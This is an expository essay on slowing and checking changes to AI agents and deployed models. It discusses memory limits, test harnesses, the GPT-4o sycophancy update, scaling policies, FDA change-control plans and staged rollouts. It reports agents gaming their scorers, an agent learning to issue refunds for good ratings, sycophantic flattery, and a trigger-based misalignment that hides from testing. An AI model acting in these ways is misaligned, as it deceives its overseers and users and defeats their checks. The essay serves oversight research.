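The simplest limit is a cap on the size of memory. Once an agent with room for 100 entries has filled them, it must delete one before it can add another. But it could still replace all 100 in a day, so limiting the rate of change also requires a limit on replacement. Expiry dates can limit how long a bad lesson lasts, unless the agent keeps recording it in new entries. If an agent has learned to give refunds to get good ratings, each new refund can add an entry with the same lesson, which will remain after the original expires.

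A quarantine puts new entries in a separate store, where they can't affect the agent until they pass a check. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread from agent to agent, proposes a version in which the agent may suggest a memory, but only the surrounding software can move it to the trusted store, and only as a structured entry with little authority. An entry such as "The customer prefers email" might qualify, but free-form advice would not. The paper acknowledges that this could make memory less expressive.

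A company can also give an agent a budget of edits per period, such as three changes to its instructions each week. This limits the rate of change directly, but correcting a typo uses as much of the budget as adding a payment tool. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a budget for mistakes instead. Suppose a statistical test has a 5% chance of approving an edit that doesn't help. If an agent proposes 100 such edits, about five will get through, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A budget for mistakes sets 5% as the total for all edits, however many there are. For example, the test could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first edit and 1.25% on the second, halving the allowance for each later edit so that the sum never exceeds 5%.

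The drawback is that later edits need ever stronger evidence. In the example, the tenth edit can have at most about a 0.005% chance of being a mistake. The agent may eventually stop changing, which the paper accepts as a choice of safety over progress. It is also unclear whether the guarantee holds when an agent proposes its own edits, since it may find edits that exploit weaknesses in the test, and each edit can change the kind of situation the agent meets next. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) combines a required margin of improvement with a cap on how complex the agent's possible predictors may become, but this cap does not limit how fast the agent changes.

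Snapshots make it possible to undo a change. The harness saves a copy of the memory, instructions and tools at intervals and logs every edit in between. Clearing a bad memory seems to help. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for memories that have gone wrong, attacks succeeded much less often when researchers asked the same questions without the memory. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that rollback only covers effects that the recovery system was built to reverse. It therefore recommends spending limits and prior authorisation for consequential actions, as well as permissions that expire. It also says that an agent shouldn't gain authority merely by creating a new tool.

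### Testing an edit before it persists

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to agents that write rules for themselves. Their harness monitors an agent's scores during a task. When it detects a problem, the agent looks at what went wrong and writes a rule to prevent it. The rule applies provisionally, and only software outside the agent's control can make it permanent.

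To decide whether to accept a new rule, the harness applies it while replaying up to three earlier failures of the kind the rule is meant to fix and up to two protected cases, in which the agent had done something well. Scores run from 0 to 1. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on at least one of the failures, and no score on any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more. If a replay isn't possible, the harness checks whether the failure becomes rarer over the next three sessions. This check is much weaker because it includes no protected cases.

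Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness discarded 1,062, 383 of them because of the replays. Of those 383 rules, 211 (55%) had fixed their target but damaged something that used to work. An agent that kept every rule that solved the problem at hand would have kept all 211. The true number of harmful rules is probably higher, because replaying only two protected cases can miss damage. The harness discarded no rules in one set of command-line tasks, where it couldn't replay anything.

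The agents completed more of their work with the harness than without it in all 16 comparisons, but the gain was clearly larger than chance would explain in only two. The study did not include an agent that keeps all its rules, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad ones.

Performance could still decline as approved rules accumulated, even though each had passed its test. In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 168 tasks in simulated everyday apps. In the first quarter, it had about 13 active rules and scored 0.017 higher than the same model without the harness. By the last quarter, it had 70 rules and scored 0.016 lower. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have contradicted one another, or that the growing collection distracted the model. But another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 47 rules on nearly the same tasks without losing its advantage.

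The harness had a second check for this problem, which replayed saved cases with all the rules in force. It missed the decline partly because it covered only cases in which something had once gone wrong, while the losses were spread over all the tasks. The check tested for a drop of 0.05 on a single case, but the average loss was smaller. Replaying an old case also might not reproduce how the agent searches a large collection of rules.

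*HarnessX* (2026) describes a more abrupt failure. Its test rejected any edit that made the agent fail a task it had previously solved. Five edits of the same type passed in a row, but performance fell by 14% after the sixth. The earlier edits had gradually made parts of the harness depend on each other, but none did enough damage on its own to fail the test.

A test that compares each new version of an agent only with the one before it can miss this sort of drift. If the test allows each edit to lower the score by 0.03, ten edits can lower it by 0.3. It would be safer to limit the total change since a person last reviewed the agent, and to compare every new version with the reviewed version as well as the previous one. Even this wouldn't detect a dependency that doesn't affect any score until the sixth edit.

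### Why a very large gain should wait

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own prompts, tools, skills and memory, but not the software that grades it. The agent is scored from 0 to 1 on two sets of tasks. Each edit may change at most 12 files, and it may not lower the score on either set by more than 0.03 or raise costs by more than half. If an edit raises the score by more than 0.3, a person must review it before it takes effect.

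Delaying even the best-scoring edits makes sense because a huge improvement is often a sign that something is wrong with the test. Ganesan's agents exploited faulty scoring four times while working on research problems. One task was to build a neural network that could add ten-digit numbers using as few adjustable values as possible. Within two and a half minutes, an agent appeared to have cut the count to one, but it had only rewritten four of the five values as fixed constants in the code, where the scorer didn't count them.

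The rule adds little work because few edits should trigger a review. However, three edits with gains of 0.2 each would avoid review, even though their combined gain is twice the threshold. The rule also has not had a real trial, because the system has tested only one edit that it wrote for itself. That edit had a gain of 0.017, and the system rejected it because it doubled the cost.

### What the limits cost in capability

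Stopping an agent from learning can reduce its accuracy, but letting it remember everything can reduce it more. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four memory policies on three agents: one that answers questions about health records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right under each policy, with the final number of memories in brackets.

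| What the agent keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting memories | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything it does | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| What an AI judge approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| What a strict check approves | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

With a complete freeze on new memories, the health agent scored 22 percentage points lower than with the strict check, the driving agent about 10 points lower and the network agent 3 points lower. But all three did at least slightly better with frozen memories than when they kept every new memory, because they repeated their own past mistakes and then stored those repeats as new memories. A selective limit on memory can therefore make an agent more capable as well as safer.

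The researchers later deleted entries that an agent had rarely retrieved over a set period. This usually reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and it cut the network agent's strictly checked memory from 860 entries to 148. When they also required that an entry had led to poor results before deleting it, the health agent's accuracy rose to 42.9% with only 248 entries.

The strict check stands in for a person who examines every result. The experiment simulated that person by comparing each answer with the known right one, but few companies have such an answer key, and checking thousands of results by hand would take reviewers a lot of time. Deleting memories can be harmful if the judge is poor. When Xiong and colleagues let the AI judge decide which memories had been unhelpful, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The agents also ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a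 small model that is now old, and stronger models may judge their own work better.

Testing every edit takes time and money. Tayebati's harness raised total spending by 72% and made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long. Most of the delay came from waiting for evaluations after each turn. The delay could be tolerable for an agent that works overnight, but much less so for one with a customer waiting.

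### Would a rate limit have caught the sudden failures?

The collapse at round 60 is a good test of the idea. Suppose the agent could have saved only one lesson every ten rounds. If it had chosen the lesson at random, the refund would probably have stayed out of its memory that time, but another unreasonable customer would eventually have come along. If it had saved the highest-rated conversation, which seems a more natural design, it might well have chosen the refund. Saving fewer lessons would probably have delayed the collapse rather than prevented it, and might not even have delayed it.

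A quarantine combined with a test would have had a much better chance of catching the bad lesson. Ten queries were enough for the researchers to see the change in behaviour, and the same ten would probably have revealed it if put to the agent before the lesson took effect. With tests every ten rounds and no quarantine, the agent could have acted on the lesson for up to ten rounds before a rollback. A service that handles a thousand conversations an hour completes ten rounds in 36 seconds, so it makes more sense to set the interval between tests in conversations than in days.

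The HarnessX failure would have been harder to prevent by slowing the edits. At one edit a week, the first five would still have looked harmless, and the drop would have come in the sixth week. Engineers who were reviewing the edits would have had more time to ask why the agent kept making the same type of change. The slower pace would also have made the cause easier to find afterwards.

A slower pace alone would also not have prevented the decline that Zhao and colleagues found. An agent that saved memories half as fast would presumably have reached the same level of harm in twice the time, and a person reading the memories one by one would have had no reason to reject any of them. Testing the agent with its whole memory could have detected the problem early, since most of the damage appeared near the start. Limiting how many memories the agent retrieves at once would also have reduced the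 harm.

Where automated tests would have helped, they wouldn't have required a long delay. The Infinity Machine evaluated its one self-written edit in 57 minutes, at a cost of $8.22. A wait of a few hours would be enough for many edits. Only edits that people must read, or whose faults take time to show, would need days or weeks.

All of this assumes that the agent can't get around the limit. Tayebati and colleagues say that their harness isn't designed for an agent that tries to manipulate the tests or store its rules somewhere else. An agent may also get around a limit without trying to. On Moltbook, the OpenClaw agents kept what they had learned in six forms, including log files, skill files and changes to Python code, so a limit on the memory file alone would not have covered most of them.

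## Updating models already in use

Most people who use AI don't choose when it changes. A company may keep a name such as GPT-4o for a year while changing the system behind it many times, and users may notice only that the answers seem different. These updates are smaller changes than a new model, but they can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day.

### What changes between named releases

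Between named releases, a developer can fine-tune the model's weights again or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see. The developer can also tighten or loosen the safety filters, which are often smaller models that check requests and answers. It can change the serving software too, which distributes requests across thousands of chips and picks each word of an answer from the probabilities that the model calculates.

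According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. To make such an update, OpenAI takes a model that has finished its main training and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might score whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. Staff often test many minor adjustments separately, then combine them into one updated model.

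These adjustments can interact because their effect depends on the balance between the signals. Suppose someone describes a bad business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Quality score | User-rating score | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
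| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Suppose a flattering answer scores higher than an honest one when user ratings count for more than a third of the total. If one team adds a user-rating signal with a weight of 20%, the honest answer still scores higher. If a second team adds a similar signal with the same weight, the flattering answer scores higher, even though each team's test of its own signal finds no problem.

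Fine-tuning a model on one task can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks, since the same weights produce all of its answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, but the change still extended far beyond the training task.

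The insecure code alone doesn't explain this result, because the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples to have the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. In another version, they trained the model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a certain trigger, and it gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present. A developer who didn't know about the trigger could have tested that model thoroughly and found very little wrong. The experiment shows how broadly a small round of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, but it doesn't show how often ordinary updates go wrong, since no company would deliberately train its chatbot on such data.

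### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an ordinary update going wrong is the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or their own interests. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

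The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of each change.

Before the launch, OpenAI had put the update through several kinds of test:

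- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat and personality, generally gave good results.
- Safety tests looked mostly at harm that a malicious user might do with the model, though they also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it.
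- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching related problems. The update scored well, and OpenAI released it despite a few people's unfavorable impressions. The company later said this was the wrong decision.

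Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The company identified the fault and started to undo it within four days of the first release, which is quick, but the update had already reached everyone by the second day.

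OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test results are good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the update that prompted these changes in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

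### Would a slower update have been safer?

A longer gap between updates probably wouldn't have prevented the sycophancy. OpenAI already averaged about ten weeks between major updates, and it doesn't mention a shortage of time in its account. Its testers raised a concern before the launch, and managers overrode it. Another month would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out what was behind the testers' concern. A rule that any unexplained doubt delays a launch by, say, two weeks would have been more useful than a longer fixed interval, because staff could have used that time to write a test for sycophancy.

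Releasing the changes one at a time might have made the cause easier to find. In the invented example, the model becomes sycophantic when the second signal is added, so engineers would have known which change to remove. But users would still have received a sycophantic model, just later. A gradual shift towards flattery might also have been harder to notice than a sudden one.

Better tests are a more direct remedy. OpenAI could have asked the model each question twice, once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and counted how often the model changed its answer to agree. But somebody has to think of the fault before the launch to test for it. OpenAI concedes that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems.

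A staged rollout relies on real use to reveal problems, and the A/B test was in effect a small first stage. The update passed because OpenAI looked largely at whether users liked it, and the new reward signal had trained the model to be liked. If OpenAI had run a longer trial and judged it the same way, it would have approved the update with more confidence. A trial might have caught the problem if someone had been reading the complaints. If OpenAI had held the rollout at 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have tried the update, which seems enough for the problem to surface.

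Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated the same kind of mistake in a bank's system for flagging suspicious customers. Analysts in the simulation review every customer the system flags but only 5% of those it clears, so they see all its false alarms but few of its misses. The rules for flagging then change, and the software proposes updates to keep up. When the software could adopt any update that reduced visible errors, it adopted 309 that made the system worse overall. In 49 of 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than a tenth of the customers it should have flagged. It had reduced false alarms partly by flagging fewer people.

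Akhtyamov also tried a stricter test, which accepted an update only if it brought a statistically clear improvement on past cases and spoiled no more than 0.5% of the answers that were already right. Of 7,449 proposed updates, 144 passed, and none increased errors on cases that the test had not used. But in the hardest setting, the test blocked the correct update in half the runs. The simulation used simple rules rather than language models, so the exact rates don't carry over to chatbots. It does show that a test can keep updates safe without limiting how often they happen, as long as the test measures the errors that users don't report.

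Slower change would have helped more in a case that Anthropic described in September 2025, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. After users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse, Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that serve the model. The first began in early August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change in how traffic was balanced raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The other two appeared within about a day of each other in late August, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

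Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to conflict. If the late-August changes had been a week or two apart, engineers could have matched new complaints to changes more easily. This would probably have shortened the search for the causes, although the tests would still have missed the bugs.

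### Retesting after a set amount of change

Some rules let a developer update a model freely but require new safety tests once enough change has built up. Anthropic had such a rule from 2023 until early 2026. It covered dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, but not the model's personality.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment once a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and related improvements, such as better prompts. Effective compute counts both extra computing power and better methods, so it quadruples when a model performs as well as its predecessor would have with four times the training compute, even if some of the gain came from better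 algorithms. Anthropic counted fine-tuning and related improvements in months because it had no good way of measuring their effect.

The compute trigger adjusts to the speed of progress, whereas the calendar trigger doesn't. Suppose that computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. The time it takes to grow fourfold is then

ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years

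or between seven and eight months. If progress doubles in speed, so that a year brings as much as two years did before, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the tests fall due after less than four months. The six-month clock for fine-tuning would stay the same, so twice as much change could pass between tests. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, two or three major ones would fit into each six-month period.

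Each model was compared with the last fully assessed one, so four increases of 50% would trigger new tests because together they made a roughly fivefold increase. Training could continue during the tests, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month of reaching the trigger, so the rule was not quite a rate limit. The policy came closest to one in a footnote about models just below a danger threshold. For these models, the official in charge could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready.

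Anthropic later loosened the rule. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on an earlier revision, the original policy required tests after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The revision extended the three-month interval to six months. It also said that Anthropic would check "routinely" whether new tests were due, which, according to the commentary, is weaker than a promise to run them at least every six months.

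Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, dropped the fourfold trigger. Under version 3.4 (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it judges that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

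The new rule better covers models that the public can't yet use, but it relies much more on judgement. Outsiders could at least argue about whether effective compute had grown fourfold, but "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that three to six months is a long time when models come out every two months, though he was less worried once he understood that other analyses would accompany new releases. He also noted that the policy requires nothing before a release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, warned that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", but they were more positive overall because the reports give the public more information, including about internal models.

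The old policy also gave the company a reason not to find danger, since a bad result could require expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that this was part of Anthropic's case for the change. A company may well be more candid in a report that can't stop a release, but such a report also does less to slow releases.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical device makers face stricter rules. In the United States, they generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is inconvenient for manufacturers whose AI improves with new data. Under a law passed in December 2022, they can ask the FDA to approve a set of planned changes together with the device itself. Changes that fit the plan then need no new application.

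The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current advice on these plans. The FDA first issued a final version in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of each intended change, the methods for developing and testing it, including what result counts as a pass, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer can't go ahead with it unless it resolves the failure. Departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

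Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports on an update to Fibresolve, AI software that helps diagnose a lung disease without surgery. The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to retrain it.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after any "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, so a provider could try to exempt a wide range of changes by describing them in general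 terms.

This rule doesn't apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Neither the American nor the European rule would normally cover a change to a general chatbot's personality.

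*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* observes that the cost of reassessment already leads many manufacturers in Europe to stop changing their medical AI models once they are on sale. This is a rate limit of zero, and it is also risky because a fixed model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change. The European reform would add change control plans to the medical device rules, but manufacturers can plan only for changes they can foresee, which is a serious limitation for newer kinds of AI.

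### One device and its approved range

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how an approved range works. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if the software's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% and the margin is two percentage points.

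A retrained version that gives clearly fewer false alarms and catches 89% of cases of real instability is inside the range, so the manufacturer can release it, tell users and record the change. But to be confident that the true figure isn't below the range's lower limit of 88%, the manufacturer would have to test the software on roughly 3,800 such cases, even if it knew that the original caught exactly 90%.

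Suppose a retrained version catches as many unstable patients as before and can also predict instability before it begins. This could save lives, but it is outside the permitted range because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer needs new approval before it can advertise and sell the device for that purpose. It would probably also need approval if it made a permitted change but tested it using a method other than the plan's.

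The harder case is a series of small losses. Suppose each update reduces false alarms a little but lowers sensitivity by one point.

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 88% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 87% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Update 4 | 86% | 1 point | 4 points |
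| Update 5 | 85% | 1 point | 5 points |

All five updates pass if the manufacturer compares each one only with the version before it, but the third fails if the manufacturer also compares each one with the original version. The FDA recommends both comparisons.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep" and simulates a subtler form, in which each new model gains slightly on one measure but loses twice as much on another. With a margin of two points, an update might lose one point of sensitivity and gain half a point of specificity, the share of stable patients for whom the software correctly raises no alert. If the next update does the reverse, both measures end up half a point lower than before the two updates. After 20 such updates, both are five points lower. In the simulation, a policy that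 compared each model only with the latest approved one consistently allowed this decline.

Comparing each update with the original device limits the total loss of performance, but only on the measures in the plan. If nobody tests the alarm separately on children, it could keep getting worse for them while the overall figure stays level. The updated device can also replace the original as the basis for comparison when the manufacturer later applies for approval of something else. A regulator does look at the device at that point, but the FDA says it doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan.

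A change control plan limits how far a device can change before someone outside the company reviews it again, rather than how quickly it can change. The FDA asks how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, and accepts answers from once a year or less to continuously. Limiting the extent of change seems better than setting a fixed interval between updates, since safe changes can go ahead quickly and more doubtful ones have to wait.

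A chatbot developer could adopt the same idea. Its plan might allow retraining on fresher data if scores for honesty and sycophancy stay close to those of the last fully reviewed version. It might also require a full review for any new reward signal. Under that plan, OpenAI could not have added the thumbs-up signal as part of a routine update. The rest of the plan would be much harder to write, because people use chatbots for so many purposes that no short list of measures covers what could go wrong.

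### Letting customers stay on a fixed version

Developers can also let customers decide when to change versions. With version pinning, a business specifies a dated version of a model in its requests and keeps getting that version until it chooses another. A hospital might switch to a new version only after testing it on its own records, while a games company might switch on the first day. Each customer effectively sets its own rate limit. Customers' testing also adds to the developer's own review, since an insurer can recognize a wrong answer about a claim far better than the developer can. However, customers duplicate much of this testing, and small ones may not do it at all.

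Pinning the weights doesn't keep constant everything that affects an answer. The serving bugs that Anthropic described would have affected customers who stayed on the same version. Akhtyamov lists other sources of change, such as different settings for choosing words or new data from a tool. He recommends also fixing those settings, recording what the tools return, and regularly sending the model the same questions to check whether its answers change. US banks have little official guidance on such matters because regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the model-risk guidance they revised in April 2026.

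Pinning also preserves faults. A customer who had pinned the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have kept it after everyone else returned to the earlier version, unless OpenAI had withdrawn it. Developers therefore need a way to force urgent fixes on customers who have pinned a version, and those customers need to know when this happens. The FDA asks medical device manufacturers whether users will be able to opt out of an update and whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

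Old versions take up expensive chips, so the developer will eventually retire them. A customer who has skipped five updates must then accept all five at once and test them by a deadline, even though any of the ten pairs of changes might interact.

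## Releasing new models in stages

Replacing a model is a bigger change than updating one, but the developer can switch some users before others. Software companies have long used staged rollouts, and AI companies now do something similar with their most capable models.

### How a staged rollout works

Suppose a company with 10 million users has a new model ready. It might proceed like this:

1. It picks a first group, say 100,000 users chosen at random, and leaves everyone else on the old model for comparison.
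2. It sets an observation time of a week, so that the stage includes both working days and a weekend.
3. It decides what to watch, such as crashes, complaints and the share of sampled conversations in which a reviewer finds a dangerous or dishonest answer.
4. It writes down in advance what each result will lead to. If nobody finds a serious harm and complaints stay near the old level, the new model goes to 10% of users. If complaints rise for no known reason, the rollout waits. If the model causes a serious harm, everyone returns to the old one.
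5. It repeats the process at 10% and perhaps 50% before giving the model to everyone.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but without it a company can find reasons to proceed despite a warning, as OpenAI did when testers raised doubts about GPT-4o.

The best group to receive a new model first depends on what the company is worried about. A random sample of users gives the best forecast of how the model will behave with everyone else. Employees are easier to question and can catch obvious faults before any customer sees them. A company worried that criminals will misuse the model may prefer a few vetted organisations, though it will then learn little about ordinary use.

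### How much a clean stage proves

If the first group uses the model n times without a certain harm, the harm may still be possible but rare. Let p be the chance that a single use causes it. The chance of getting through n independent uses without seeing it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when np is about 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a harm that happens once in 100,000 uses, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 uses without that harm.

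In the table, the first group makes 100,000 requests a day, and all 10 million users together make 10 million.

| Rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Time with the first group | Harms per day at that rate after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 45 minutes | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 1 |

A model that causes no harm for three days could therefore still cause nearly 100 harms a day after full release. That may be tolerable if each harm is a wrong opening time, but not if it is a deleted company database. Moving to the second stage would shorten the 300 days to 30, but would expose ten times as many people.

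One incident raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need around 470,000 uses with no second incident to get the same assurance. The rule also assumes that somebody notices every harm. If users and reviewers catch only one in ten, the company needs 3 million uses instead of 300,000.

### Harms that short stages miss

Even a large number of uses can come from too few people to reveal a rare harm. Suppose a model harms only users who are prone to delusions, by agreeing with them, and that one user in 10,000 is prone to them. A first group of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including no such users. If each person made 300 requests, the company could see 300,000 harmless uses and still know almost nothing about this harm.

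A delayed harm is harder to catch, because more use doesn't make it appear sooner. If the harm takes 30 days of conversation to appear, and the company expands access from 1% of users to 10% after a week and to everyone after two, the first cases will appear on day 30, when every user has had the model for at least 16 days. To catch the harm in the first stage, the company would have to keep the model at 1% of users for more than a month, and longer still to work out the cause.

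The assumption that p stays the same also fails when people attack the model. An expert may need weeks to find a way around a model's safeguards, but anyone can copy the method afterwards. A rate of zero among ordinary customers in the first week is very weak evidence about the rate after somebody posts instructions online.

### The CrowdStrike failure

Staging works best against faults that are common, immediate and obvious. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent an update with such a fault to all its customers at once.

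CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released a small data file for recognising one type of attack. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file didn't fix the crashed machines, many of which couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time, and CrowdStrike took six days to get about 97% of its Windows customers' machines back online.

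According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the July file used 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software had never needed to read it. The July file required a particular value there, which made the software read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files also had a fault and failed to reject the July file.

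CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, first to employees and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it treated the recognition files as data rather than software, and sent them out several times a day without staging because attackers move quickly. A ten-minute trial on a thousand machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

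Afterwards the company began releasing these files in stages too, starting with its own machines, and let customers decide when to receive them. It also made the software check the length of its list, widened its tests and hired outside reviewers. AI developers can easily leave the same gap by releasing a new model in stages over weeks, then changing the system prompt for every user in an afternoon.

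### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months as early as 2019. It announced the model in February, saying it could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It first published the weights of a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger versions in May and August, and finally the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November.

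During that time OpenAI looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts, and the full model scored only slightly higher than the next largest version, 6.9 out of 10 against 6.7, so releasing it looked like a small step. The delay could not have lasted much longer anyway, because two graduate students had built their own copy of the full model by August with about $50,000 of computing.

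OpenAI released GPT-2 to everyone in increasingly capable versions, whereas Anthropic released a single version of Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of users. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026. In April, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An Anthropic employee quoted by TechSpot said that the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

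The programme was soon finding flaws faster than people could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or well over a thousand a week. On 2 June the company opened the programme to about 150 more organisations that could meet its requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Later that month, four months after it first had Mythos-class models, it made them generally available with stronger safeguards against hacking.

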